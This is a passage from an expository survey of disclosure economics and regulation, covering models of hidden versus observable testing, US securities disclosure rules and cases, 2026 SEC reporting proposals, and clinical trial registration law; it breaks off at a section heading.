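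Under a mandate, buyers can believe that a silent firm has not tested, because the law would have made it publish the result. The firm can therefore sell an untested product for $70 and earn $40. If it tests, it earns either $70 or $10, which also averages $40, so it gains nothing from even a free test and will refuse one if it dislikes risk. As a result, buyers could learn nothing under the law when they would have learned everything without it. More generally, Dahm and colleagues point out that if a firm's profit rises in a straight line with buyers' beliefs about quality, a firm that must disclose has no incentive to pay for information.

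But buyers' ignorance does not reduce surplus in this example, because firms make and sell both versions of the product anyway. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes "mere foreknowledge" from socially valuable information, which can raise the value of the thing sold. With a $30 production cost, the test result is mere foreknowledge. If the test cost $10 per firm, every firm would still pay for it under voluntary disclosure to get a better price, and the money would be wasted.

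Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. In the $100-or-$40 example, a mandate makes a test worth nothing to the firm when the information has no use, and $5 when the information would save society $5. Shavell's conclusion differs from Polinsky and Shavell's because his seller can charge the full expected value. In their model, the firm's keenest customers keep some of the gain from good news, so a mandate can give the firm too little incentive to test.

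Shavell reaches a different conclusion for buyers who investigate. Suppose an oil company is deciding whether to survey a farm that it might buy. If it had to tell the farmer about any oil it found, the farmer would raise the price, and the company might not recover the cost of the survey. It might then never do the survey, and the oil would stay in the ground. Buyers may therefore need the freedom to keep silent so that they have a reason to gather useful information.

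### Sellers who already suspect the answer

Shavell assumed that, before anyone investigates, the seller knows no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider sellers who know more, such as a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years, suspects there is water beneath it, and can hire a surveyor to find out.

Suppose a house is worth $100,000 if it is dry and $40,000 if it is not. A buyer who knows about the water can fix the problem for a net gain of $20,000. A survey costs $10,000. Nine owners in ten think there is a 10% chance of water, and the tenth thinks there is a 90% chance. Buyers cannot tell these owners apart, so a house without a survey sells for the average, $89,200.

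The worried owner's survey would add $18,000 of value on average, well above its $10,000 cost. But if she must disclose the result, she can expect to sell for only $64,000, or $54,000 after paying the surveyor. She does better by skipping the survey and selling at the average price, so the owners whose surveys would be most useful have the least reason to commission them.

Bar-Gill and Porat also find that some owners may test too much even under a duty to disclose. Those who are confident that their houses are dry may pay for surveys that are not worth their cost, to distinguish themselves from owners with worse houses. In the paper's basic model, mandatory disclosure is still better than voluntary disclosure, which encourages even more surveys and lets sellers hide bad results that buyers need to know about to make repairs.

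Voluntary disclosure can be better than mandatory disclosure when the model's assumptions are relaxed. This may happen if some sellers face much higher survey costs than others, if sellers can improve the house before the sale, or if buyers can act on suspicion alone, for instance by treating a whole house for termites without knowing that it has any.

They also propose a compromise in which the seller must reveal what she knows, but only after the contract is signed. Bad news would no longer lower her price, so she would be more willing to investigate than under an ordinary mandate, and the buyer would still learn about the water in time to fix it. This rule sometimes does better than the other two. It would need safeguards, because a buyer who received bad news could quickly resell the house to someone who had not heard it.

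Voluntary disclosure has a further difficulty if buyers can ask questions. Suppose a buyer asks the seller whether she investigated and got bad news. She can truthfully say no if she never investigated, but if she is hiding a bad report, she must admit it, lie, or arouse suspicion by refusing to answer. Bar-Gill and Porat conclude that if the law requires a truthful answer, a single question turns voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure. A legal right to keep bad news private therefore has to include permission to lie about having it.

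## Hidden testing compared with observable testing

A receiver who could watch the whole investigation would not need a disclosure law, because the sender could not hide any results. But being watched changes how much the sender investigates, and the receiver can end up knowing less than if the testing were hidden.

### Extra research to prove honesty

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) studies a biased sender who can report his research selectively. If the receiver cannot see how much research he does, he does more than he would if she could. In equilibrium he also discloses everything he finds, and he ends up worse off than if she could see how much he did.

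Suppose a battery is worth $100 to the buyer if the manufacturer's claim is true and nothing if it is false. The claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the buyer pays what she expects the battery to be worth. The manufacturer has time for one test, which is 80% accurate and costs $10.

If the buyer can watch, the seller doesn't test. A pass would raise the price to $80 and a failure would lower it to $20, so he would get $50 on average, the same as without a test.

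If the buyer cannot see whether the seller has tested, she has to guess what his silence means. Suppose she took it to mean that he had not tested, and paid $50. He would then always test, because he could sell for $80 after a pass and stay silent and sell for $50 after a failure. That averages $65, or $55 after the $10 cost of the test. She therefore treats silence as a failed test and pays $20. The seller now has to test and show any pass, and he gains nothing by hiding a failure. He earns $40 on average after paying for the test, instead of the $50 he would earn if she could see that he had not tested.

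In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the same suspicion makes firms test more under voluntary disclosure. Henry points out that the extra research can benefit society, so compulsory disclosure can reduce welfare. In the example, a law that forced the manufacturer to reveal any result would let him skip the test and still sell for $50.

Henry also identifies cases in which the sender withholds evidence, which make compulsory disclosure more attractive. As Dye argues, a sender can withhold evidence if the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any. If a quarter of manufacturers in the example had no way to run the test, those that failed it would keep quiet, because they would earn $32 by staying silent instead of $20.

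A sender can remove the receiver's doubt about hidden results if she knows how many tests he can run. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* points out that he can run exactly that many and show her every result. Even uninformative tests work, since they use up his capacity and so prove that he has hidden nothing.

### A company that stops testing when watched

In Henry's model, the sender prefers observable testing. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, found that hidden testing can benefit both sides if they partly agree. She applies her model to companies that study a drug after it has reached the market, while a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. Both want to keep a safe drug and withdraw an unsafe one, but the company's safety standard, the lowest probability of safety at which it would keep the drug, is lower than the regulator's.

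Testing is free, and the company can stop at any time before a deadline. At a random moment, testing may prove that the drug is safe or that it is unsafe. Proof of safety tends to arrive sooner than proof of danger, so the longer the company tests without finding either, the less likely the drug is to be safe.

Suppose 80% of such drugs are safe, the regulator's standard is 70%, and the deadline is two years away. Proof arrives at a rate of 1 per year for a safe drug and 0.2 per year for an unsafe one. The chance of having no proof after *t* years is then e^(−*t*) for a safe drug and e^(−0.2*t*) for an unsafe one. Out of 1,000 drugs, the numbers still without proof are:

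| Time spent testing | Safe drugs without proof | Unsafe drugs without proof | Chance that a drug without proof is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.67 years | 408 | 175 | 70% |
| 2 years | 108 | 134 | 45% |

When the regulator can observe testing, a company with no proof after 0.67 years (about eight months) has to choose whether to keep testing. If it stops, the regulator will keep the drug on the market, because the chance that the drug is safe is exactly 70%. If it continues and still has no proof after two years, she will withdraw the drug.

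Across the 1,000 drugs, stopping the tests leaves 175 unsafe ones on the market, while continuing removes all of those but also 108 safe ones. A company with a standard of 30% considers an unsafe drug left on the market 3/7 as bad as the loss of a safe one. It therefore considers stopping as bad as losing 75 safe drugs, and it stops because continuing would lose 108. By then, testing has caught only 25 of the 200 unsafe drugs, or 12.5%.

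When the regulator cannot watch, the same company tests for the full two years and reports only proof of danger. This catches 66 of the 200 unsafe drugs (33%), and the regulator withdraws them. She hears nothing about the other 934, but 800 of them (86%) are safe, which is well above her standard, so she keeps them all. She knows that these include 242 drugs without proof either way, which she would withdraw if she could identify them. But she is better off than when she could watch, because she removes 41 more unsafe drugs and no safe ones. The company is better off too, since it also wants those 41 drugs off the market.

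The company stays silent even when it has proved a drug safe. If it published those proofs, any drug it stayed silent about would have only a 45% chance of being safe, and the regulator would withdraw it.

A company with a standard of 42% considers an unsafe drug left on the market 0.72 times as bad as the loss of a safe one, so stopping would be as bad for it as losing 127 safe drugs. That is more than 108, so the company tests to the end whether or not its testing is observable. Hidden testing therefore produces no extra evidence, and it lets the company keep drugs on the market that the regulator would have withdrawn.

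The last column of the next table counts leaving one unsafe drug on the market as losing 7/3 safe drugs, the ratio a 70% standard implies.

| Company's standard | What the regulator sees | Unsafe drugs withdrawn (of 200) | Safe drugs withdrawn (of 800) | Regulator's loss, in safe drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everything | 25 | 0 | 408 |
| 30% | Only what the company reports | 66 | 0 | 313 |
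| 30% | The full record, 34% of the time | 112 | 37 | 243 |
| 42% | Everything | 200 | 108 | 108 |
| 42% | Only what the company reports | 66 | 0 | 313 |

The third row shows a compromise that Herresthal proposes, in which the regulator inspects the company's record at random. An inspection risk of about 34% is just low enough for the company with the 30% standard to keep testing. The regulator gets the extra evidence and can sometimes act on all of it, so she does better than under full secrecy or constant observation.

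Herresthal predicts that trial registries will improve regulators' decisions when the conflict of interest is small and hurt both regulators and companies when it is large. This is hard to apply because a regulator would need to know the company's private standard quite precisely. In the example, the ranking of hidden and observable testing reverses when that standard crosses 38%.

### What the benefit of secrecy depends on

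The result holds only if tests cost little. For the company with the 30% standard, the tests remaining after eight months are worth only about 3% of the value of a safe drug, because they will probably not prove the drug unsafe. If they cost more than that on average, the company would skip them even if it could run them in secret.

It also needs a deadline. With four years instead of two, a drug still without proof at the end would have only a 14% chance of being safe. The company with the 30% standard would then want to withdraw it too, so secrecy would make no difference. With unlimited time, the company would learn the truth and the two sides would agree.

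The company must also care about serious errors. If it wanted to keep the drug on the market regardless of safety, it would run no tests in this example, hidden or observable, because the regulator starts out willing to keep the drug.

The direction in which beliefs drift also matters. If a lack of news made the drug look safer, further testing that produced no proof could never turn the regulator against it. A company whose testing was observed would then have no reason to stop testing, so secrecy could not help it.

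Finally, the regulator has to trust a company that reports nothing. Herresthal's model has another equilibrium, in which the regulator withdraws any drug she hears nothing about, and the company then behaves as if she could observe its testing. Trust can also break down if delay is costly, because a company with proof of safety would publish it immediately to get an early decision, and the regulator would infer that a company still silent had no such proof. Herresthal finds that trust can survive delay costs if evidence builds up gradually instead of arriving as proof.

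Secrecy helps because it stops the regulator from acting on weak bad news. She could get the same benefit with observable testing if she could commit to keeping the drug unless the tests proved it dangerous. The company would then have no reason to stop testing early, and the tests would catch the same 66 unsafe drugs. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) makes the related point that privacy never helps a principal who pays an agent to experiment, because any contract that works with private findings is also available when the contract can depend on them.

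Letting the company decide would produce the same outcome. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models drug approval with costly research and finds that letting the party that does the research decide is best for society if information is expensive enough.

### Senders who design their own tests

The company in Herresthal's model can choose only when to stop testing. A sender who can also choose how demanding a test to run may respond to secrecy by running a stricter test.

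*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) gives the example of a professor who wants a raise. The dean thinks there is a 20% chance that his research is good. She will give him a small raise if she comes to think the chance is at least 40%, and a big one if she thinks it is at least 80%. The professor values the small raise at 1 and the big one at 1.2.

If the dean can see every test the researcher runs, his best choice is a lenient test that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass raises her belief that the research is good to exactly 40%, and he gets a small raise half the time.

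If the dean can't see the professor's tests, she will not trust a pass on this one. After passing, he could secretly run a second test that settles the question, show her the result if it is good, and otherwise show only the first pass. So if he shows only the first pass, she will suspect that he failed the second test. His best choice is a single strict test that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass raises her belief that the research is good to 80%, so he gets a big raise a quarter of the time and has no reason to test further. The professor's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the dean makes better decisions.

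In other cases a sender can adjust his test so that secrecy changes nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) describes a customer who thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad and will adopt it only if she becomes at least 75% sure that it is good. If she could observe the test, the seller's best test would pass every good product and a third of the bad ones.

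Now suppose the customer cannot watch the testing, and each seller has a one-in-two chance of being able to run only one test, a one-in-four chance of two, a one-in-eight chance of three, and so on. The seller switches to a test that passes only 20% of bad products, repeats it as often as he can, and shows one pass if he gets any. Across all sellers, a third of bad products pass at least once, so a pass still means a 75% chance that the product is good. The customer allows for the repeated attempts and adopts the same share of good and bad products as before.

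Arieli and Stewart show that a sender who tests in secret can often do as well as one whose tests are observed, even when partial evidence would win a professor a small raise from the dean and better evidence could win a big one. But their main result lets the receiver hold any belief after unexpected evidence. The dean could dismiss a surprise second test, however conclusive, which would remove the professor's reason to run it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* requires the receiver to accept what the evidence proves. Under that rule, secrecy can leave the sender worse off if the receiver is unsure enough about how many tests he can run. The rule fits hard evidence better, since few deans would ignore conclusive proof just because it was unexpected.

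*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) adds the possibility that a test produces no evidence, which gives the sender an excuse for silence. In the paper's example, an entrepreneur chooses a test of her project and then decides whether to show the result to an investor. If tests often produce no evidence, she chooses one that reveals only whether the project's quality is above a pass mark.

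The pass mark is higher if the investor cannot see which test she chose until she shows him a result, so a pass is stronger evidence when she chose the test in secret. As tests become more reliable, the pass mark falls if her choice is secret and rises if it is public. It falls under secrecy because reliable tests make silence look worse, so she becomes more eager to have a pass to show. Once tests are reliable enough, secrecy makes no difference to her choice.

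### When the sender can prove only part of what he knows

Secrecy can also leave the receiver with weaker evidence. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies senders who learn in private and can prove only some of what they learn. In its example, the sender wants the receiver to believe a claim with a 25% chance of being true, and learning is free. He gets a payoff of 1 if her belief reaches 40% and 3 if it reaches 80%. His only proof is a certificate he can obtain if his evidence puts the probability at 50% or more.

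If the receiver could watch the sender learn, he would look for evidence that raised the probability to 80%, and he would find it 31% of the time. If she can't watch, she has no reason to assume that the evidence behind a certificate is that strong. Weaker evidence earns the same certificate and is easier to find, so he would settle for less and less until the evidence was only just strong enough to qualify. She therefore takes a certificate to mean a probability of 50%, and he obtains one half the time. He hides nothing he learns, but he learns less than he would if she were watching, and his average payoff falls from 0.94 to 0.5.

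A stricter certificate fixes this. If the sender can also prove a probability of 90%, he looks for evidence that strong, and the receiver ends up better informed than if she had watched him. Escudé finds that the receiver does best when the sender can prove only certainty, because he then learns the whole truth and reveals it. This requires learning to be free, since a sender who could not afford conclusive evidence would have no reason to look for anything weaker.

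## What securities law makes firms reveal

In the models, a disclosure law requires the sender to reveal every finding he holds. American securities law requires less. A company that sells shares to the public must answer a fixed list of questions at set times, and must not tell investors half-truths, in those answers or elsewhere.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, wrote most of the disclosure requirements. Its Regulation S-K contains the questions about matters outside the financial statements, such as the company's prospects and its executives' pay. Some apply only to material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Because the questions are standard, a company cannot limit its reports to flattering topics. But most of them are about the state of the business, and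 few are about how the company arrived at its answers. For example, managers who try several ways of estimating losses from unpaid bills must report the estimate they chose, but not every one they rejected.

### When a company says nothing

*Macquarie* shows how the two tools work together when a company leaves out something on the list. A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

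Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), arguing that Item 303 of Regulation S-K had required Macquarie to report the cap as a known trend or uncertainty. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that violating Item 303 does not by itself support such a suit. The investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. Its other example of a half-truth was a seller of land who mentions two roads that may be built nearby but not a third that might cut through the property.

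Moab and the federal government argued that investors know what Item 303 requires, so they take a report that mentions no trend to mean the company knows of none. Buyers in the economic models reason the same way when they trust a disclosure mandate. The Court rejected the argument because it would turn an anti-fraud rule into a disclosure rule.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also makes a company liable to investors if it leaves required facts out of a registration statement, the document it files before selling securities to the public. If a company leaves required facts out of an annual or quarterly report without making its statements misleading, enforcement falls mainly to the SEC, which can act on a violation of Item 303 alone.

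### Opinions and the inquiry behind them

A company can also mislead by stating a sincere opinion without revealing how little work went into it. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11.

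In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor may take it to imply something about the inquiry behind it. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, the statement could be misleading. The Court also gave the example of an executive who sincerely believes that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market but has never looked at her competitors' specifications.

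This comes close to requiring a company to reveal its investigation, but the company need not report every finding. Suppose six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts. The company can say that it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if he turns out to be right, because investors expect opinions to rest on a balance of evidence. By this reasoning, a company that calls its battery reliable after one success and three failures is at greater legal risk than one that does so after seven successes and one failure.

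The Court also required investors who challenge a company's inquiry to identify particular facts about what the company did or did not look into, or what it knew. They usually have to do so before they can demand internal documents, because federal law generally suspends such demands until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

A federal appeals court applied *Omnicare* to drug testing in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). Sanofi had expressed optimism that regulators would approve its multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada, without revealing that the US Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly raised concerns about its single-blind trials, in which patients or their doctors know which treatment the patient is receiving. The court ruled for Sanofi, reasoning that sophisticated investors know that companies and regulators discuss such matters, and that Sanofi did not have to disclose every fact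 that cut against its optimism.

### Changing auditors

A company that dislikes its auditor's judgment can look for another auditor with a more convenient view, a practice called opinion shopping. The SEC expanded Item 304 of Regulation S-K in 1988 to expose this practice.

When a company changes auditors, it must disclose whether the old one resigned or was dismissed. It must also report any disagreement from the last two fiscal years or since, even a resolved one, that the auditor would have mentioned in the audit report if it had not been resolved.

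The company must then disclose certain consultations it had with the new auditor during the same period, before hiring it. These include asking how to account for a particular transaction or what kind of audit opinion to expect, if the answer came in writing or was an important factor in the company's decision. The company must describe the new auditor's view and state whether it also consulted the old one. The old auditor receives a copy of the company's account and writes a letter stating whether it agrees, and the company files that letter publicly. Few other disclosure rules call for a statement from someone who saw part of the search and no longer works for the sender.

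Item 304 covers only the auditor that the company hires. If a company consults four firms and three object to its accounting, it can hire the fourth and report only that firm's view. If it keeps its old auditor instead, Item 304 requires no report.

In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox estimated that companies in the United Kingdom would have received unfavorable audit reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. His results suggest that companies can successfully shop for favorable audit opinions, but his study does not test Item 304, which applies to companies that report to the SEC.

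### Advertising part of a track record

An investment adviser who holds 40 stocks could advertise the five that did best. The SEC calls this extracted performance, meaning the results of a subset of a portfolio's investments. Its Marketing Rule, adopted in 2020, allows an adviser to advertise such results only if the adviser also provides the results of the whole portfolio or offers to provide them promptly. The rule also requires advisers to choose results and time periods in a fair and balanced way.

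Advisers who advertise returns before fees must generally show returns after fees as well. In 2023 the SEC's staff applied this requirement to extracts from a portfolio, including the return on a single investment. The staff relaxed that position in March 2025. An adviser may now show an extract's return only before fees if the advertisement also shows the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees, at least as prominently and over a period that includes the extract's entire period.

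The relaxed version has an advantage for a reader worried about selection. She no longer sees the effect of fees on the five chosen stocks, but an adviser who uses this option must show her the result for all 40 without being asked.

The rule is weaker on backtesting, in which advisers try out strategies on past data. Advisers must have policies to ensure that these hypothetical results suit the audience, and must explain the criteria and assumptions behind them. But the rule does not expressly require them to disclose how many other strategies they tested. An adviser who backtests 20 worthless strategies and advertises the best one benefits from chance in the same way as a researcher who runs 20 analyses on random data and reports the best result. Advisers, like broker-dealers, must keep records that the SEC can inspect, but clients do not see them.

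### Incubated funds

The Marketing Rule does not cover advertisements for mutual funds registered with the SEC, which are subject to separate rules. Fund companies can select among whole portfolios by starting several funds privately and opening only some of them to the public, a strategy called incubation.

Suppose a company starts five funds whose managers have no skill, so each fund's annual return over the trial period differs from the market's only by luck, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best of the five will beat the market by about 3.5 points a year. If the company opens that fund to the public and closes the others, the fund's advertised record will be accurate but useless for predicting future returns.

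In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Richard Evans (2010) looked for this pattern among new American stock funds from 1996 to 2005. Fund companies do not announce which funds they incubated, so he compared each fund's starting date with the date it received a ticker symbol, which funds typically get when they open to the public. He classified funds with a gap of more than a year as incubated, and these made up about 23% of the total.

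During incubation, these funds beat other new funds by 3.5 percentage points a year after adjustment for risk. Once they opened, investors put more money into them, but their performance advantage disappeared. Funds chosen for lasting skill should have kept at least part of their lead.

Evans also found that incubation inflates average returns in research databases, which include the early records of the funds that later opened to the public. Excluding small funds did not remove the bias, but excluding returns from before the ticker date did. Anyone who knows to check the ticker date can use it as a crude form of registration, but it marks when a fund opened to the public, not when the company started it, and it does not show how many funds the company closed.

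The SEC has occasionally acted against advertisements for incubated funds. In 1999 it fined the adviser Van Kampen $125,000 over a fund that had gained about 62% in its first year. Van Kampen had not told investors that more than half the gain came from shares in hot initial public offerings, which had a disproportionate effect because the fund was so small. The case concerned the source of that one fund's return, not how many funds the company had tried.

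### Shopping for credit ratings

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. It can ask several agencies for preliminary ratings and publish the most favorable. Even if every agency is honest and their errors average zero, the highest of three ratings will on average be too high. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the excess averages about 0.85 standard deviations of the error.

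In October 2009, after many highly rated mortgage securities had collapsed, the SEC proposed to make ratings shopping visible. A company that used a rating to sell registered securities would have had to disclose preliminary ratings from other agencies and any final ratings it had obtained but not used. Investors would have seen much of the company's search for a rating, including the unfavorable results.

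The SEC never adopted the proposal. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act sought to make rating agencies more accountable by removing an exemption that had protected them from Section 11 liability when companies included their ratings in registration statements. The agencies then refused to let companies include the ratings. To keep the market working, SEC staff allowed issuers of asset-backed securities to omit rating disclosures that the rules otherwise required. The change therefore removed ratings from the documents in which the SEC had wanted to expose ratings shopping.

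The SEC did adopt a different remedy for structured products, such as bonds backed by pools of mortgages. Since 2010, issuers have had to let rival rating agencies see the information they give the agency they hire, so that rivals can publish unsolicited ratings. Rivals have rarely done so, since nobody pays them for the work.

Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that structured securities rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. Ratings shopping would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between securities with one rating and those with several. Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt (2017), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping, and Bias*, traced the bias to investors' uncertainty about whether an issuer has unpublished ratings. The same kind of uncertainty protects a silent manager in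 Dye's model, and the SEC's failed proposal would have reduced it for ratings.

### Whether compulsory disclosure helps investors

George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), an early test of the federal disclosure laws of the 1930s, compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from around 1950, after the SEC had begun reviewing them. Stigler found that buyers did little better in the later period, relative to the market as a whole. Returns varied less from one issue to another, which he took as a sign that regulation had kept risky new companies out of the market.

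Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied in the same year that the reduced variation was a benefit, because disclosure is supposed to make bad surprises rarer. Carol Simon (1989) found that average returns on established companies' new issues did not change much after the 1933 law. Buyers did better, however, on new companies' shares sold outside the New York Stock Exchange, the shares investors had known least about.

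George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) examined the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which introduced regular reporting. About 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies in his sample already published their sales figures voluntarily before the Act. If the law gave investors valuable information, the other 38% should have been the most affected, but he found no measurable benefit. His comparison could not detect gains that reached both groups, such as greater confidence in the market. Sales were also only one of the items companies had to report.

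In *Empowering Investors*, Roberta Romano (1998) drew on this evidence to argue that companies should be able to choose which state's or country's securities rules apply to them. Investors would pay less for shares in companies that chose bad rules, so companies would have a reason to choose good ones. Merritt Fox (1999) objected that a company's disclosures also help its competitors and investors in other companies. Since the company pays the cost but gets only part of the benefit, it would choose rules that require too little disclosure, even if investors priced its shares correctly.

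A better test came in 1964, when Congress extended the rules for listed companies to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the affected companies with listed companies that already followed the rules. From the time the law was proposed until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than shares in the comparison group, after adjustment for other factors known to affect returns. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

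The higher share prices show that investors valued the new rules, but some of the gain may have come at the expense of company insiders. Greenstone and colleagues could not separate these transfers from newly created value. They suggest that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests.

Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found larger costs among very small companies. From 1999, companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small stocks, had to file reports with the SEC or leave. Roughly three-quarters of those that had not been filing left for the Pink Sheets, a market with fewer requirements, where their shares became harder to trade. Shares became easier to trade both for companies that began filing and for those that had been filing all along.

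The gain for existing filers supports Fox's argument, since other companies' disclosures appear to have helped them. But the companies that left told investors no more than before, and their shareholders lost liquidity. The two studies suggest that a mandate can benefit investors in larger companies but fail in a market that small companies can easily leave. Neither study tested whether companies became less selective about what they investigated or reported.

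### The SEC's position in late 2026

On May 5, 2026, the SEC under its chair, Paul Atkins, proposed letting public companies file one semiannual report instead of the three quarterly reports it has required since 1970, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes amendments to permit optional semiannual reporting*. Companies would still report quarterly unless they opted out, as King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) explains. Atkins has said that the market should decide how often companies report.

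By August 8, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the change, according to a count in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. People who write to the SEC are not a representative sample of investors, but professional bodies such as the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, also warned of wider information gaps, according to Almazora (2026), *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. In late November, when the change was still a proposal, a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

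Under the semiannual reporting proposal, companies would still decide whether to publish quarterly earnings releases and hold earnings calls, Atkins (2026) noted in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*. The proposal would move some quarterly information from mandatory to voluntary disclosure. Unraveling should work fairly well here, because investors know that managers have quarterly figures and would be suspicious if a company stopped publishing them.

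On November 13 the SEC (2026) also proposed cutting the number of executives whose pay a company must detail, typically five or more, to two in most cases. The threshold for reporting an executive's perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000. The existing rules stay in force in the meantime (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

A broader proposal, a "materiality overlay", would let companies omit anything Regulation S-K asks for if it is not material, which would affect how investors interpret silence. Atkins (2026) discussed letters recommending it in July, in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*. Some of the letters suggested exceptions, such as executive pay. Atkins thinks the approach may help the SEC find the "minimum effective dose of regulation", according to Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins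 Addresses Materiality and Shareholder Proposal Reform*.

The overlay would spare investors some clutter, but each company would judge for itself what to leave out. Without exceptions, it would also cover Item 304. A company that had consulted its new auditor about a disputed transaction could decide that the consultation was immaterial and omit it, and investors could not tell that company from one that had no such consultation.

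## Registration and results reporting for clinical trials

Medicine has gone further than securities law, under which investors rarely learn how many attempts came before the one they see. In the United States and Europe, anyone who tests a new drug on patients generally has to list the trial in a public registry and publish its results there, whatever they are.

### From the Paxil lawsuit to the 2007 law

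In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant Paxil. Doctors were prescribing it to children and teenagers, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it only for adults. According to the complaint, the company had run at least five studies in young patients and had publicized only one, whose results were mixed. The others failed to show that the drug worked and suggested that it might increase suicidal thinking. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

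In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began in July 2005 or later. It gave companies a reason to register every trial, because they could not know in advance which ones they would want to publish. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry run by the US National Institutes of Health, rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

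The editors could refuse to publish unregistered trials, but they could not make anyone publish the results of registered ones. Congress added a duty to report results in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The UCLA Anderson Review recounts that the painkiller Vioxx, which some 80 million people had been taking, had also left the market in 2004 after its manufacturer belatedly released data linking it to heart problems.

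### What the law requires

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before approval. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in a few people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on a larger group. The 2007 law covers controlled drug trials from phase 2 onward and most device trials that measure health outcomes. A trial must also have a link to the United States, such as an American study site. In *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, Califf, then FDA commissioner, wrote that the law covered less than 15% of the almost half a million trials on the registry.

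King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) sets out the deadlines, which apply to the sponsor (the company, university or person in charge of the trial) unless the sponsor has passed the duty to the lead researcher.

| Step | Deadline | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Register the trial | 21 days after the first participant enrolls | None for covered trials |
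| Submit the results | One year after the last participant's final check or treatment for the main outcome | Up to two more years if the product, or the new use, still lacks approval; extensions for good cause; rare waivers |
| Respond to a warning (a "pre-notice") | 30 days | None |
| Correct the violation after a formal notice of noncompliance | 30 days, after which daily fines can begin | None |

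The registry entry must name the trial's secondary outcomes and its primary outcome, which is the main result the researchers will use to judge the treatment. The reported results must cover all of these outcomes and list serious side effects. The law therefore requires part of a pre-analysis plan as well as registration and results reporting, but sponsors do not have to fix every detail of the analysis in advance.

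The reporting duty was slow to become effective. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, dates the law's practical start to trials whose results fell due after January 2018. For older trials, the government had told sponsors that they did not have to post results if the FDA approved the product only after the trial ended. A federal court in New York rejected that reading of the law in 2020.

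### What doctors can infer from a missing result

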